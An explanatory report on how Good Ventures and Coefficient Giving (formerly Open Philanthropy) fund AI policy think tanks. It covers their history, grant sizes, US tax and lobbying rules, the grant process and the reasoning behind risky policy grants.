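# How Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures fund AI policy work at think tanks

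## The donors, the grantmaker and the think tanks

Good Ventures is the private foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter. It gives mostly on the advice of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Together they are the largest philanthropic source of money for work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Much of that money pays for technical research, and part of it goes to think tanks, policy institutes and fellowships meant to shape how governments regulate AI.

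### A foundation without staff

Tuna and Moskovitz met on a blind date in 2009, soon after he had left Facebook to start Asana, a software company. Two years later they founded Good Ventures, intending to give away the vast majority of their wealth but with no cause in mind. In *Our Story*, they recall that Tuna took the lead and treated the task like a reporting assignment, reading the history of philanthropy and interviewing hundreds of people. Most told the couple to follow their passions, which did little to help them find where their money would do the most good.

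Holden Karnofsky gave them a more useful answer. He had co-founded GiveWell, which searches for the charities with the best evidence behind them, and he told the couple about iodine deficiency, a major cause of intellectual disability. Adding a little iodine to table salt prevents it. The couple began to wonder how many other problems had such cheap solutions and so few people working on them.

Unlike most foundations of its size, Good Ventures never hired programme officers to research where to give. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview with Stanford University's centre on philanthropy (Stanford PACS), Tuna explained that rich donors with open minds had almost nowhere to turn for advice. She and Moskovitz therefore helped build a source of advice outside their own foundation, so that its research and recommendations could serve other donors too.

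The couple's fortune has since gained a second source, Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic, one of the frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models). In an article that Jacobine (2026) reposted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, the New York Times expected the stake to be worth billions at the company's stock-market debut in November 2026.

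### From GiveWell Labs to Coefficient Giving

The joint project started in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, a branch of GiveWell free to consider any cause anywhere. Tuna joined GiveWell's board that April. A year later, Karnofsky (2012) announced in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* that the two organisations would "act as a single team" wherever their interests overlapped, with one list of priorities and one process for handling funding requests. Each kept full authority over its own funds. Karnofsky admitted that the arrangement was unusual, possibly because it was a bad idea.

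In 2014 the project took the name Open Philanthropy Project. "Open" meant both that it would consider many causes and that it would explain itself publicly. At first, staff published notes from nearly every conversation they had with experts. This practice did not last. Coefficient Giving acknowledged in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that "radical transparency didn't scale well" as the organisation grew.

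Open Philanthropy separated from GiveWell on 1 June 2017. By then most staff worked on one project or the other, and the two used very different standards. GiveWell wanted strong evidence, while Open Philanthropy was willing to back debatable bets with large possible benefits. Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, wrote that he did not want the second kind of work to damage GiveWell's reputation for thorough and fairly uncontroversial research. Open Philanthropy became a limited liability company, which left its staff free to recommend spending on things other than charities. According to GiveWell (2017), in an account last updated in December 2025, Tuna still sits on GiveWell's board, and GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, sits on Coefficient Giving's.

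Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, after it had begun working with more donors. For most of its history it had worked, in its own words, "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". In 2024 it opened a fund against lead poisoning that raised over $125 million from a dozen donors, and other joint ventures followed. Outsiders still treated Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as the same thing, which discouraged the kind of donor Open Philanthropy now hoped to attract. When it changed its name, it also turned its programmes into funds that any donor with enough money can join. Coefficient Giving's *Our History* puts the staff at more than 150.

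Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy are distinct organisations, and Good Ventures makes its own grant decisions. But Open Philanthropy called its own work "the primary basis" for those decisions, and the donors help govern their adviser. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving, and *Dustin Moskovitz*, a short biography published by Coefficient Giving, lists him as a board member. Other donors supplied roughly a fifth of the money in 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported at the time of the renaming that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years, most of it to global health. The money for AI policy therefore probably still came overwhelmingly from one couple, at least until the renaming.

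### How AI became a cause

Coefficient Giving compares causes before it looks at charities within them, using three tests. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, set them out in the 2025 essay that announced the name Coefficient Giving. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness depends on how much philanthropic money the problem already attracts, since an extra dollar usually goes further where there is little other funding. Tractability is the degree to which more funding would bring progress.

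This way of thinking has much in common with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of giving and working that do the most good. Berger told the editor of the news site Semafor that he considers the movement's goal close to the core of what Coefficient Giving does, though he thinks the name has taken "a lot of reputational hits" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Many of his staff come from outside the movement, but Coefficient Giving pays for a good deal of its infrastructure.

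Open Philanthropy decided in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, that AI met the three tests. It reasoned that even a small probability of an enormous effect on the future justified attention, and that hardly anyone else was funding work on it. It was concerned with transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and with catastrophic risk, the chance of global harm from misuse of such systems or loss of control over them. Neither Tuna nor Berger, who now lead the organization, was an early enthusiast. Tuna told Stanford PACS that for most of her time in philanthropy she cared most about global health, and that she did not fully share her colleagues' urgency about AI until the pace of progress changed her mind. Berger has described similar doubts.

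Work on these risks falls into two broad kinds. Technical safety researchers try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and to detect when they don't. AI governance covers the norms, laws, policies and institutions that affect how people build and use AI. Companies can have commercial reasons to do some technical safety work, but governance has fewer natural backers. Berger's essay gives an economic explanation for this. The rewards for a more capable model go quickly to the firm that builds it, while the risks are uncertain, distant and borne largely by other people, so competition pushes firms to spend too little on safety.

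### What a think tank does and who pays for it

A think tank produces policy research and advice for governments and the public. Its staff write reports and short memos, brief officials and legislative aides, testify at hearings and send comments on proposed rules. Some think tanks are part of universities, such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Others are independent, such as the Institute for Progress in Washington, which works on science funding and skilled immigration as well as AI.

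Officials listen to think tanks mainly because they are short of time and expertise themselves. An aide in the US Congress may cover a dozen subjects and have no training in most of them. That aide has good reason to call someone who can explain on short notice how a chip export rule would work, and who was right the last time. Timing matters too, since a detailed proposal may go unread for years until a crisis or a new administration suddenly creates demand for it. Caleb Watney, who co-founded the Institute for Progress, cited the value of "well-vetted ideas on the shelf" and thoughtful people in the room when he made the case for funding such institutions. He was speaking on his appointment as the grantmaker's head of US public policy, in Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026).

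Think tanks supply people as much as papers. They employ former officials, who know which office handles what, and their younger staff leave for government jobs, taking their views and contacts with them. Berger told Smith that philanthropy can pay for technical expertise before a government is ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the experts. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes the same mixture in the funder's early grants, which supported scholarships, careers advice and research, as well as training and advice for governments through CSET and the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington.

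Think tanks earn very little from policy work because they give their reports away, and the officials who use them rarely pay. If the advice leads to a better law, the benefit spreads across the public, and no single person gains enough to cover the cost. Some older institutes get part of their money from endowments or government contracts. A new one working on AI has no endowment, and the companies with the strongest commercial interest in AI are the ones its proposals would regulate. That leaves foundations and rich individuals to fund it. Tuna told Stanford PACS that Coefficient Giving's AI work includes support for think tanks working on policy responses.

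Officials take a think tank seriously partly because they believe its conclusions are its own. Every large donor, whether a company, a government or a foundation, gives sceptics a reason to doubt its independence.

### How much money there is

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, from malaria to farm animals, Berger reported in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). More than $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures. In 2024, the total was $650 million, according to an Open Philanthropy recruitment notice. Good Ventures has distributed more than $5 billion since its founding, according to Moskovitz and Tuna. In September 2026, Smith put Coefficient Giving's total to date, which includes other donors' money, at $7 billion.

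The AI figures count different things. Coefficient Giving has publicly listed 226 grants for 2025 under its AI fund and its general fund for catastrophic risks, worth about $400 million in total. That rough sum excludes any unpublished grants. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post from around September 2026, Coefficient Giving gives a lower figure for 2025, $351 million, up from $168 million in 2024, and describes the work as "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding". It is unclear whether that description includes policy grants.

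In a 2026 job advertisement, Coefficient Giving's *[CLOSED] GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, the organisation reported that its AI Governance and Policy team directed over $140 million in 2025. Its technical safety team directed $157 million that year, up from $46 million in 2024. Together these come to about $300 million, which leaves room within the $351 million for training and recruitment programmes, so the $351 million may well include governance. On these numbers, governance took about a third of the published AI total and perhaps a seventh of everything Coefficient Giving directed.

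The $140 million covers more than grants to think tanks. The team also funds evaluations of AI models, methods for verifying international agreements, information security and basic research on strategy, and the advertisement doesn't break the total down by type of recipient. A think tank that works on housing or immigration as well as AI may get money from another fund, which the $140 million would not include.

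The sums for 2026 are much larger, and they grew faster than Coefficient Giving expected. In his March letter, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. According to the job advertisement, the organisation expected around $1 billion for AI and biosecurity together. By about September, it was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI alone, having committed $352 million in August. Some of these commitments will pay for two or three years of a grantee's work, so spending will lag behind.

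Neither forecast gives a separate figure for governance. A reorganisation has also made it harder to extend the 2025 figure to later years. In July 2026, US AI policy began moving to a new team under Watney. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run the whole governance portfolio, kept the rest as "AI Governance & International Policy".

Even at this pace, AI has not displaced the older causes. Smith reported that Coefficient Giving was on course to give $2 billion in total in 2026, about half of which would go to charities that GiveWell recommends. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have committed $4.5 billion to these charities for the three years to 2028.

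### The path of the money

The money for a typical think tank grant comes from Moskovitz and Tuna's private wealth, which they transfer to Good Ventures or a similar charitable vehicle. Staff at Coefficient Giving look for organisations worth funding, or try to get new ones started, investigate how much each could use, and then recommend grants. When the company became independent, Karnofsky stressed that it would employ people but would not make grants directly, so Good Ventures or another donor's fund generally pays the think tank.

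The think tank spends the money on salaries for staff who produce reports and briefings and train people. The effect on policy is less certain. An official has to read the report or take the meeting, then persuade colleagues who have also heard from companies, campaigners and other think tanks. If a law or rule does change, it may take years, and by then a dozen organisations may have asked for the same thing.

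## The legal route from donor to think tank

US tax law allows a private foundation to support a think tank that lobbies, as long as the foundation does not earmark its money for lobbying. The law defines lobbying narrowly, so most of AI policy researchers' work does not count. Donors who want to pay for lobbying can use another kind of organisation, but they lose the tax deduction.

A lot therefore depends on which body makes the payment. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists the bodies that award the grants its staff recommend. They include Good Ventures, donor-advised funds, a charity called Coefficient Giving Advisors, and the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, formerly the Open Philanthropy Action Fund.

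Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code exempts charities from income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. Most independent American think tanks are public charities, which draw their money from a broad public. A charity funded by a single family, like Good Ventures, is a private foundation and faces stricter rules. The Action Fund is a "social welfare organization" under section 501(c)(4), not a charity.

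| Payer | Legal form | Lobbying | Election campaigns | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | Private foundation | Heavy tax on paying for it | Forbidden | Full list of grants |
| Donor-advised fund | Account at a public charity | Within the charity's limit | Forbidden | The charity's grants, but not which donor advised them |
| Coefficient Giving Advisors | Public charity | Within its limit | Forbidden | Grants, but not donors |
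| Coefficient Giving Action Fund | Social welfare organisation | No limit | Allowed if not its primary activity | Grants, but not donors |

### What counts as lobbying

The most important definition here is in *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. An organisation lobbies directly if it contacts a legislator, a legislator's staff or an official who helps to shape legislation, refers to specific legislation, and expresses a view on it. Grassroots lobbying targets the public and must also encourage people to act, for example by giving them a senator's phone number. The legislation need not exist yet, as long as there is a specific proposal that the organisation supports.

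Legislation means the work of Congress, state legislatures, local councils and voters in a referendum, but not of executive agencies. In one of the regulation's examples, a state passes a law requiring day care providers to have a licence, and a week later an organisation sends the responsible agency detailed proposed rules, which is not lobbying. By the same reasoning, a think tank can write a complete chip export rule, send it to the Commerce Department and press officials to adopt it, and none of the cost counts as lobbying. Agencies make much of AI policy, so this is a large exemption.

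A treaty that needs the Senate's consent counts as legislation once the president's representative begins to negotiate it. A think tank that works on international AI agreements could therefore promote a proposal freely for years and then find that promoting it counts as lobbying.

The regulation also exempts "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research", even when it concerns a bill. A report may conclude that Congress should pass a particular bill if it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. The think tank may not send it only to people on one side of the issue, and the report may not directly urge readers to contact legislators. The regulation gives the example of a pesticide study that endorses a pending Senate bill and names undecided senators. The study counts as research unless its last line tells readers to write to those senators. A fact sheet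 that backs the bill and leaves out the contrary evidence doesn't count either.

Advice to a congressional committee is also exempt if the committee requests it in writing, even if the advice includes opinions on the legislation. *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives two examples of replies that don't qualify. In the first, a senator's staff telephone an organisation, which replies with a report opposing a Supreme Court nominee. In the second, the senator asks in writing. Neither reply qualifies because the request has to come from the committee or the chamber, though the report might still be exempt as research. An aide's call therefore doesn't protect a think tank that replies by urging a vote for a bill. A think tank can safely explain how a bill would work, whoever asks, if it doesn't take a side.

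Research can count as lobbying if it is later used to lobby. If a think tank writes a report endorsing a bill, then mails it to 10,000 people with a letter urging them to contact Congress, the postage counts as grassroots lobbying, and so may any of the report's costs that the think tank paid in the six months before the mailing. The think tank can keep the report's costs from counting by first distributing the report widely without the letter. A foundation that paid for the report is normally not treated as having funded lobbying, unless lobbying was its main purpose or it should have known that lobbying was the think tank's main purpose.

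These rules favour the way think tanks already work. A charity can call for the same vote in a petition or in a 60-page report, but only the petition counts against its lobbying allowance.

### What a private foundation may pay for

Section 4945 of the tax code taxes private foundations on "taxable expenditures", including money spent to influence legislation. The rate was 10% when Congress created the tax in 1969, according to an IRS training text. It is now 20%. A foundation that fails to correct the expenditure in time owes a further 100% of the amount spent, as the law firm Robinson Bradshaw's *Understanding the Limits on Lobbying by Grantmakers* explains. Managers who knowingly agreed to the spending can owe up to $10,000, and up to $20,000 more if they refuse to correct it.

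The same tax covers spending to influence a specific public election. Since 1954, a separate law has banned public charities from campaigning for or against candidates, and a charity that does so can lose its tax exemption. So neither Good Ventures nor a think tank that is a charity can back a candidate who favours AI regulation.

A general support grant is money that an organisation may spend on any of its work. Under the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, such a grant to a charity that lobbies is normally free of the tax if the foundation has not earmarked it for lobbying. An earmark requires a written or oral agreement, so knowing that the charity lobbies is not enough. In the IRS's example, a charity tells a foundation that it lobbies the state legislature on mental health law, and the foundation gives it general support. The foundation owes nothing, even though the charity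 later spends the grant on lobbying.

A project grant pays for a defined piece of work. According to the IRS's *Specific project grants*, a foundation's grants to a project in a given year may not exceed the part of the project's budget for that year that is not for lobbying. If a think tank budgeted $150,000 of a $1 million, one-year project for lobbying, Good Ventures could give up to $850,000 without tax, provided it did not earmark any of the money for lobbying. If it gave $900,000, the extra $50,000 would be a taxable expenditure, and the initial tax would be $10,000.

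The limit applies to each foundation separately, so a second foundation could supply the remaining $150,000. Foundations would then have paid for the whole project, including the lobbying, without owing any tax.

The foundation may rely on the think tank's own budget, or on a signed statement from one of its officers, unless it has reason to doubt them. The regulation illustrates this limit with an example. A charity budgets half of a $100,000 project for lobbying but spends $90,000 on lobbying. The foundation owes no tax on the $40,000 it gave that year. But if it learns of the overspending and then gives another $40,000, and the charity again spends $90,000 on lobbying, $30,000 of the second grant is taxable.

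Many foundations are stricter than they need to be. Alliance for Justice's *Project Grant Rule* (2023) reports that many of them forbid any lobbying with project grants, which removes the tax risk. But a think tank with such a grant has to find other money for even a short meeting about a bill. This is one reason grantees care so much whether they get general support or a project grant.

### How much a think tank may lobby

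Even when a grant is legally safe for the foundation, the think tank's own lobbying is limited. By default, lobbying may not be a substantial part of a public charity's activities, and the law sets no numerical threshold for "substantial". A charity that wants a numerical limit can file a one-page form to elect the expenditure test, which is based only on the charity's spending.

The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives a charity's lobbying allowance as 20% of the first $500,000 it spends on its mission in a year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest. A charity that spends $10 million gets $225,000 from the first three steps and $425,000 from the remaining $8.5 million, for a total of $650,000. Political Law Briefing (2026) gives the same scale and notes that grassroots lobbying may take up no more than a quarter of the allowance, which here would be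 $162,500.

A charity that goes over its limit pays a 25% tax on the excess. It loses its exemption if its lobbying spending over four years averages more than 150% of the limit, according to the IRS instructions for reporting lobbying.

The allowance stops growing at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year. That is very little for a large institution. A policy centre inside a university would have to share one allowance with the rest of the university, if the university had elected the test at all. The limit probably isn't much of a constraint for a think tank of ordinary size, since a $10 million budget allows $650,000 of lobbying, which pays for several full-time lobbyists, and the exempt work doesn't count.

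### Staying a public charity

Relying on one donor can also threaten a think tank's status as a public charity. To keep that status, it usually has to show that at least a third of its support over five years came from the public, government or other public charities. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025), gifts from any one private donor count toward that third only up to 2% of total support. Spouses count as one donor, so Moskovitz and Tuna could not avoid the cap by splitting a gift. Public Counsel's *Public Support Test 2020* (2025) explains that the cap forces charities to find a broad range of supporters.

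A think tank that received $20 million over five years, $15 million of it from one foundation and the rest in small gifts, would fail the one-third test. The foundation's money counts as public support only up to 2% of the total, or $400,000. The $5 million in small gifts counts in full, which brings public support to $5.4 million, or 27%. With the same total, the think tank would have passed if the foundation had given no more than about $13.7 million.

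The think tank can still qualify under a fallback test, which requires only 10% public support but also depends on "facts and circumstances". It has to explain on its tax return why it should be treated as publicly supported. The IRS looks at whether it keeps trying to raise money from the public, where its support comes from, whether its board represents broad public interests, and whether it serves the public directly. At 27%, a think tank that publishes its research and actively raises money has a reasonable case. If the foundation had given $19 million of the $20 million, public support would be 7% and the think tank would fail the fallback test too.

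A think tank that fails both tests, and has no other route to public charity status, becomes a private foundation. It then owes tax on its own lobbying, and its funders can no longer use the safe harbours for grants to public charities. New organisations don't face the tests in their first five years, which gives a think tank that started with one large grant time to find other donors. Universities qualify as schools whatever their sources of income, so a university centre such as CSET doesn't need to pass the tests.

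### Donor-advised funds and other donors

A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, called the sponsor. The donor takes the tax deduction when paying money in, and later recommends where it should go. The sponsor owns the money and makes the grant. Inside Philanthropy's *Open Philanthropy Project* reported that the Silicon Valley Community Foundation held one such fund for Open Philanthropy's grants.

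This route can change the result of the public support test. The 2% cap does not apply to gifts from other publicly supported charities, and most large sponsors are in that category. If the $15 million in the example had come through a donor-advised fund, all of it could have counted as public support, unless the donor had earmarked it for that think tank when paying it in. The think tank's public support would then rise from 27% to 100% even though it still depended on the same donor, so the test is a poor guide to a think tank's independence.

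Sponsors may earmark grants for lobbying, but private foundations that do so must pay tax. Alliance for Justice's *How can foundations support policy change* notes that such a grant counts against both the sponsor's lobbying limit and the grantee's. A sponsor that has elected the expenditure test has a limit of at most $1 million a year for all its donors together, so it has good reason to restrict such grants.

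Coefficient Giving Advisors is also a public charity, and the same lobbying rules apply. It houses funds that several donors share. In 2025, Open Philanthropy said these included one for lead poisoning and one for economic growth.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, stated that funding might come from Good Ventures or from any of more than 20 other philanthropists. The tax that Good Ventures faces also applies to donors who give through a private foundation, but not to those who give personally. The think tank's own lobbying limit applies in either case.

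### The Action Fund

The Congressional Research Service (2010) explained that social welfare organisations may lobby without limit, and may take part in election campaigns if this is not their primary activity. Donors cannot deduct gifts to these organisations, so the complaint that taxpayers subsidise the politics of the rich largely does not apply to the Action Fund.

ProPublica's page of tax data, *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, shows that the fund started in 2016 with about $55 million, and that in 2024 it took in $83.2 million and spent $58.6 million. Tuna was its president that year, and Moskovitz, Berger and Karnofsky were directors. Most of the money probably comes from Tuna and Moskovitz.

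Most of it goes to causes other than AI. Kindora, a database for fundraisers, lists grants from the Action Fund's recent filings, and the largest are for criminal justice and malnutrition. The AI grants are smaller:

- $2.9 million in general support for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that campaigns on AI policy.
- $400,000 in general support for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.
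- $400,000 to the Federation of American Scientists for policy change on AI.
- About $342,000 for AI policy to IFP Action, the advocacy arm of the Institute for Progress.

The Action Fund can pay for ordinary research as well as lobbying, so a grant from it does not prove that the grantee lobbied. A charity that does lobby with this money must still stay within its own lobbying limit, which is a good reason for a think tank to set up a separate advocacy arm, as the Institute for Progress has done.

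There may soon be a second vehicle of this kind. *Open Philanthropy Policy Fund*, AI Analytics' page of IRS data, lists a social welfare organisation of that name in Palo Alto, with a ruling date of January 2026 and no financial data yet.

### What the filings reveal

Good Ventures has to disclose the most. Private foundations file a public return, Form 990-PF, which the Hewlett Foundation says includes a complete list of the year's grants. The National Center for Family Philanthropy's *What is the 990-PF and who needs to fill one out?* advises foundations to give each grantee's name, address and tax status, and the purpose of the grant. Readers can therefore look up how much Good Ventures paid a think tank and find a brief description of the grant's purpose.

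Public charities and social welfare organisations file Form 990, which lists their larger grants to American organisations and reports their lobbying, but the public copy omits their donors' names. If a think tank receives money from a donor-advised fund, its readers may never learn who recommended the grant unless the think tank or the donor tells them. Coefficient Giving's limited liability company is not tax-exempt and files no such return, so the main record of what its staff recommend is the public grants database, which is published voluntarily.

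Tax returns also arrive late. The newest Action Fund return on ProPublica covers 2024, so nobody can yet use these filings to check the much larger sums that Coefficient Giving has committed in 2026.

### Grantees outside the United States

A British or European think tank is usually not a public charity under US law, so Good Ventures cannot rely on the safe harbour when giving it general support. Good Ventures must either establish that the think tank is equivalent to an American public charity or take "expenditure responsibility", which means checking the grantee beforehand, signing an agreement that rules out lobbying with the money, collecting reports on how the grantee spends it, and reporting to the IRS. Coefficient Giving warned foreign applicants to expect additional due diligence, and possible delays where their countries regulate money from abroad.

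An American partner makes this easier. Some foreign organisations set up a US affiliate, and the Action Fund's grant to the British-based Centre for the Governance of AI went to a corporation in New York. Others use a fiscal sponsor, an American charity that receives and manages money for someone else's project. That is probably why Kindora shows $110,000 for research on AI policy in the European Union and Latin America going to a charity in Towson, Maryland.

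## How a grant is found, judged and renewed

Most grants that Coefficient Giving recommends begin when a staff member notices an organisation and contacts it. Some begin with an open call for proposals, such as the one on AI governance that closed on 25 January 2026. That call's process is easier to trace because Coefficient Giving had to explain it to applicants it didn't know.

### From a short form to a payment

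Applicants began by filling in an expression of interest form, which Coefficient Giving suggested should take no more than an hour. The work had to relate to catastrophic risks from AI, preferably in one of six subject areas, including law and international agreements. Universities, charities, companies and individuals in any country could apply. Staff aimed to answer most applicants within one week and all of them within three, but planned to explain refusals only rarely.

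Successful applicants then wrote a full proposal, which Coefficient Giving expected to take two to six hours, and waited up to three more weeks to hear whether it would investigate. One staff member leads each investigation and asks what the applicant wants to do, what might go wrong, and how a larger or smaller grant would change the plan. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a typical investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months.

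If the investigator still favours the project, they write up the case for their manager and senior leaders, who often decide within two weeks. Coefficient Giving calls a yes at this point "conditional approval". It then formally recommends the grant to Good Ventures or another funder, which makes its own legal checks and the final decision. In 2024, the median time from approval to payment was 22 days for American charities, 50 for American universities and 76 for foreign universities. Judging by these figures, an American think tank with an ordinary proposal would probably have waited between two and a half and six months in total, and spent about 25 hours on the application.

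Grants almost never fail at the last step. More than 99.5% of those that reached conditional approval were funded, and grantees cancelled or postponed most of the others.

That figure overstates how compliant the donors are. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the AI governance team, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum under the username lukeprog that the other philanthropists his team advises decline most of its recommendations (lukeprog 2024, *lukeprog's Quick takes*). The figure and his statement can both be true if staff usually find a willing donor before they seek approval. A donor's preferences would then matter most when staff decide what to investigate.

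### The six criteria

Coefficient Giving told applicants that it would judge proposals as a whole, with these considerations in mind:

- Theory of change: a plausible account of how the work would make a catastrophe less likely or less severe.
- Track record: success with similar projects, or other signs of promise.
- Strategic judgment: an ability to decide well under uncertainty, to reason openly and to give large problems more weight than small ones.
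- Project risks: an awareness of the main ways the project could fail or do damage, and of which ones matter most.
- Cost-effectiveness: a reasonable budget, counting the time that the project would take from other people.
- Scale: a grant whose size suits the evidence so far.

The short form mainly tested theory of change, track record and judgment. Coefficient Giving published no weights or scores for any of the six criteria, so a lot depends on the investigator.

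A first grant was usually between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years. If the work went well, a larger grant could follow, sometimes before the first had run out. Coefficient Giving preferred that other funders support projects needing less than $200,000 a year, but it would consider these projects if those funders had said no.

Coefficient Giving set a higher bar for general support than for project grants, because everything an organisation might do is harder to judge than a single project. It wanted a record of relevant success, sound finances and plans that resembled what had worked before. An established think tank can meet these conditions more easily than a new one, which is likely to start with a project grant and its tighter lobbying rules. Coefficient Giving also discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims and preferred researchers who worked with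 an established institution.

Open Philanthropy advised applicants that familiarity with its thinking about AI would probably improve their chances, though it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. According to Muehlhauser, the organisation has funded hundreds of people who reject basic premises of its work on catastrophic risks, including some who doubt that AI poses such risks at all. But people who are already in the staff's social and professional circles know better how to present a project.

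### Why the funder accepts so many failures

Karnofsky explained the reasoning behind risky grants in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy on what he called "hits-based giving". He suspected that a few enormous successes account for most of the good that philanthropy does and make up for many failures, so he was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail. In his example, a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 early deaths is worth the same as one with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, because the expected number of deaths prevented is 500 in both cases.

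Karnofsky argued that foundations are well placed to take such risks because they don't have to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide audience. He pointed to the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the farm research behind the Green Revolution, and to Katharine McCormick, who paid for crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. He admitted that these examples might make such giving look more successful than it is, because failed gambles are harder to find.

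Open Philanthropy also had an example of philanthropy influencing policy. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force that produced a report on the danger of loose nuclear weapons. Ash Carter, who co-wrote the report, presented its findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the senators introduced a bill that Carter helped draft, and the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. When Muehlhauser told this story in December 2020, he conceded that Open Philanthropy might never fund anything in AI governance with as much impact.

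Hits-based giving changes what counts as a good reason for a grant. Karnofsky did not want to require strong evidence, which is scarce on neglected subjects and especially hard to get for attempts to influence policy. He also did not want staff to follow expert opinion or avoid controversy. He worried that they would pass over good grants that were hard to explain publicly, so he had other people write the public explanations after the decision.

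He also accepted some risk from personal ties. Many of his friends belonged to the effective altruism movement, and he thought he would miss some of the best ideas if he excluded them as advisers or applicants. Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with grantees in August 2017. Coefficient Giving requires investigators to disclose close relationships internally and keep a list of those that could cause a conflict of interest.

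Karnofsky expected many outsiders to think the organisation overconfident and poorly informed, and he accepted that they might sometimes be right. His safeguards were to study a field deeply, look for the best counter-arguments, and consider the worst plausible result of a grant as well as the best.

Bad judgement is slow to show in a funder's results. Even if a funder chooses well and each grant has an independent 10% chance of success, ten grants in a row will all fail about 35% of the time. A funder with poor judgement would have a similar record for years, particularly in policy, where even successes are hard to confirm.

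### When success could do harm

The argument so far treats failure as a waste of money and nothing worse. A policy grant can also achieve its aim and leave the world worse off. Muehlhauser called doubt of this kind sign uncertainty, since it concerns whether the effect of reaching a goal has a plus or a minus sign. He used two imaginary grants of $1 million each to show how much it matters:

| | Failure does no harm | Failure may do harm |
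|---|---|---|
| Chance of 100 units of benefit | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of no effect | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of 100 units of harm | 0% | 20% |
| Expected benefit | 40 units | 20 units |
| Cost per unit of benefit | $25,000 | $50,000 |

Both grants have the same chance of doing good. The possible harm reduces the expected benefit from 40 units to 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, so each unit costs twice as much, even though the grant that could do harm is twice as likely to help as to hurt.

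Each percentage point of probability that moves from "no effect" to "harm" lowers the expected benefit by one unit. At a 30% chance of harm, each unit costs $100,000, and at 40% the expected benefit is zero. If the possible harm were twice as large as the possible benefit, a 20% chance of harm would cancel the expected benefit.

Open Philanthropy compares grants with a minimum standard for good done per dollar, so the cost per unit matters. A grant can have a positive expected value and still fall below it. In practice nobody can measure the units or the probabilities, so the calculation is a way to compare guesses.

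Muehlhauser encountered this problem more often in AI governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other areas, such as technical research on AI safety. Tighter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or increase it by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might make politics less of a struggle over fixed resources, because economies would grow faster, but it would leave less time to prepare. Someone who funds a campaign on either question needs to know which effect is larger, and can't learn that from the campaign's success.

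Open Philanthropy responded by favouring work that could be useful whichever answer was right. Its early mixture of research, training and advice fits this approach, and some of the research examined which policy goals were worth pursuing. It supported advocacy for a goal once it came to think that goal would help. In 2024, Muehlhauser wrote that most of its AI money still went to developing talent and producing basic knowledge.

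This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a well-trained analyst can still promote a harmful law. Muehlhauser also acknowledged that grantees sometimes advocate nearly opposite policies. If both sides simply lobbied, some of the grants would cancel each other out. Open Philanthropy's approach makes more sense if debate between the grantees improves the policies.

In 2020, Muehlhauser gave regulation as his leading example of a goal whose effects might be good or bad. By 2024, he thought frontier developers needed "substantial regulatory guardrails", though he did not estimate how far the risk of harm had fallen.

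### Checks and renewals

After paying a grant, Coefficient Giving does not normally require formal written reports, although the law requires them for some grants, including many to foreign organisations and those that involve lobbying. For most grants, the investigator asks for an update about every six months, by phone or on a form. The update covers progress, difficulties and any questions left open when Coefficient Giving approved the grant. Small grants may have no check-ins.

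When a grant that is eligible for renewal nears its end, a new investigation starts. It focuses on what the grantee has done with the money and whether another round is worthwhile. It can be quicker than the first investigation, and staff may skip the early review if the new grant isn't much larger.

A renewal can also be much larger than the grants before it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, recently received a recommendation for $68 million over three years, more than twice what it had received in the previous four years. Coefficient Giving has been encouraging its strongest grantees to ask for more money, including for bigger computing budgets and higher salaries.

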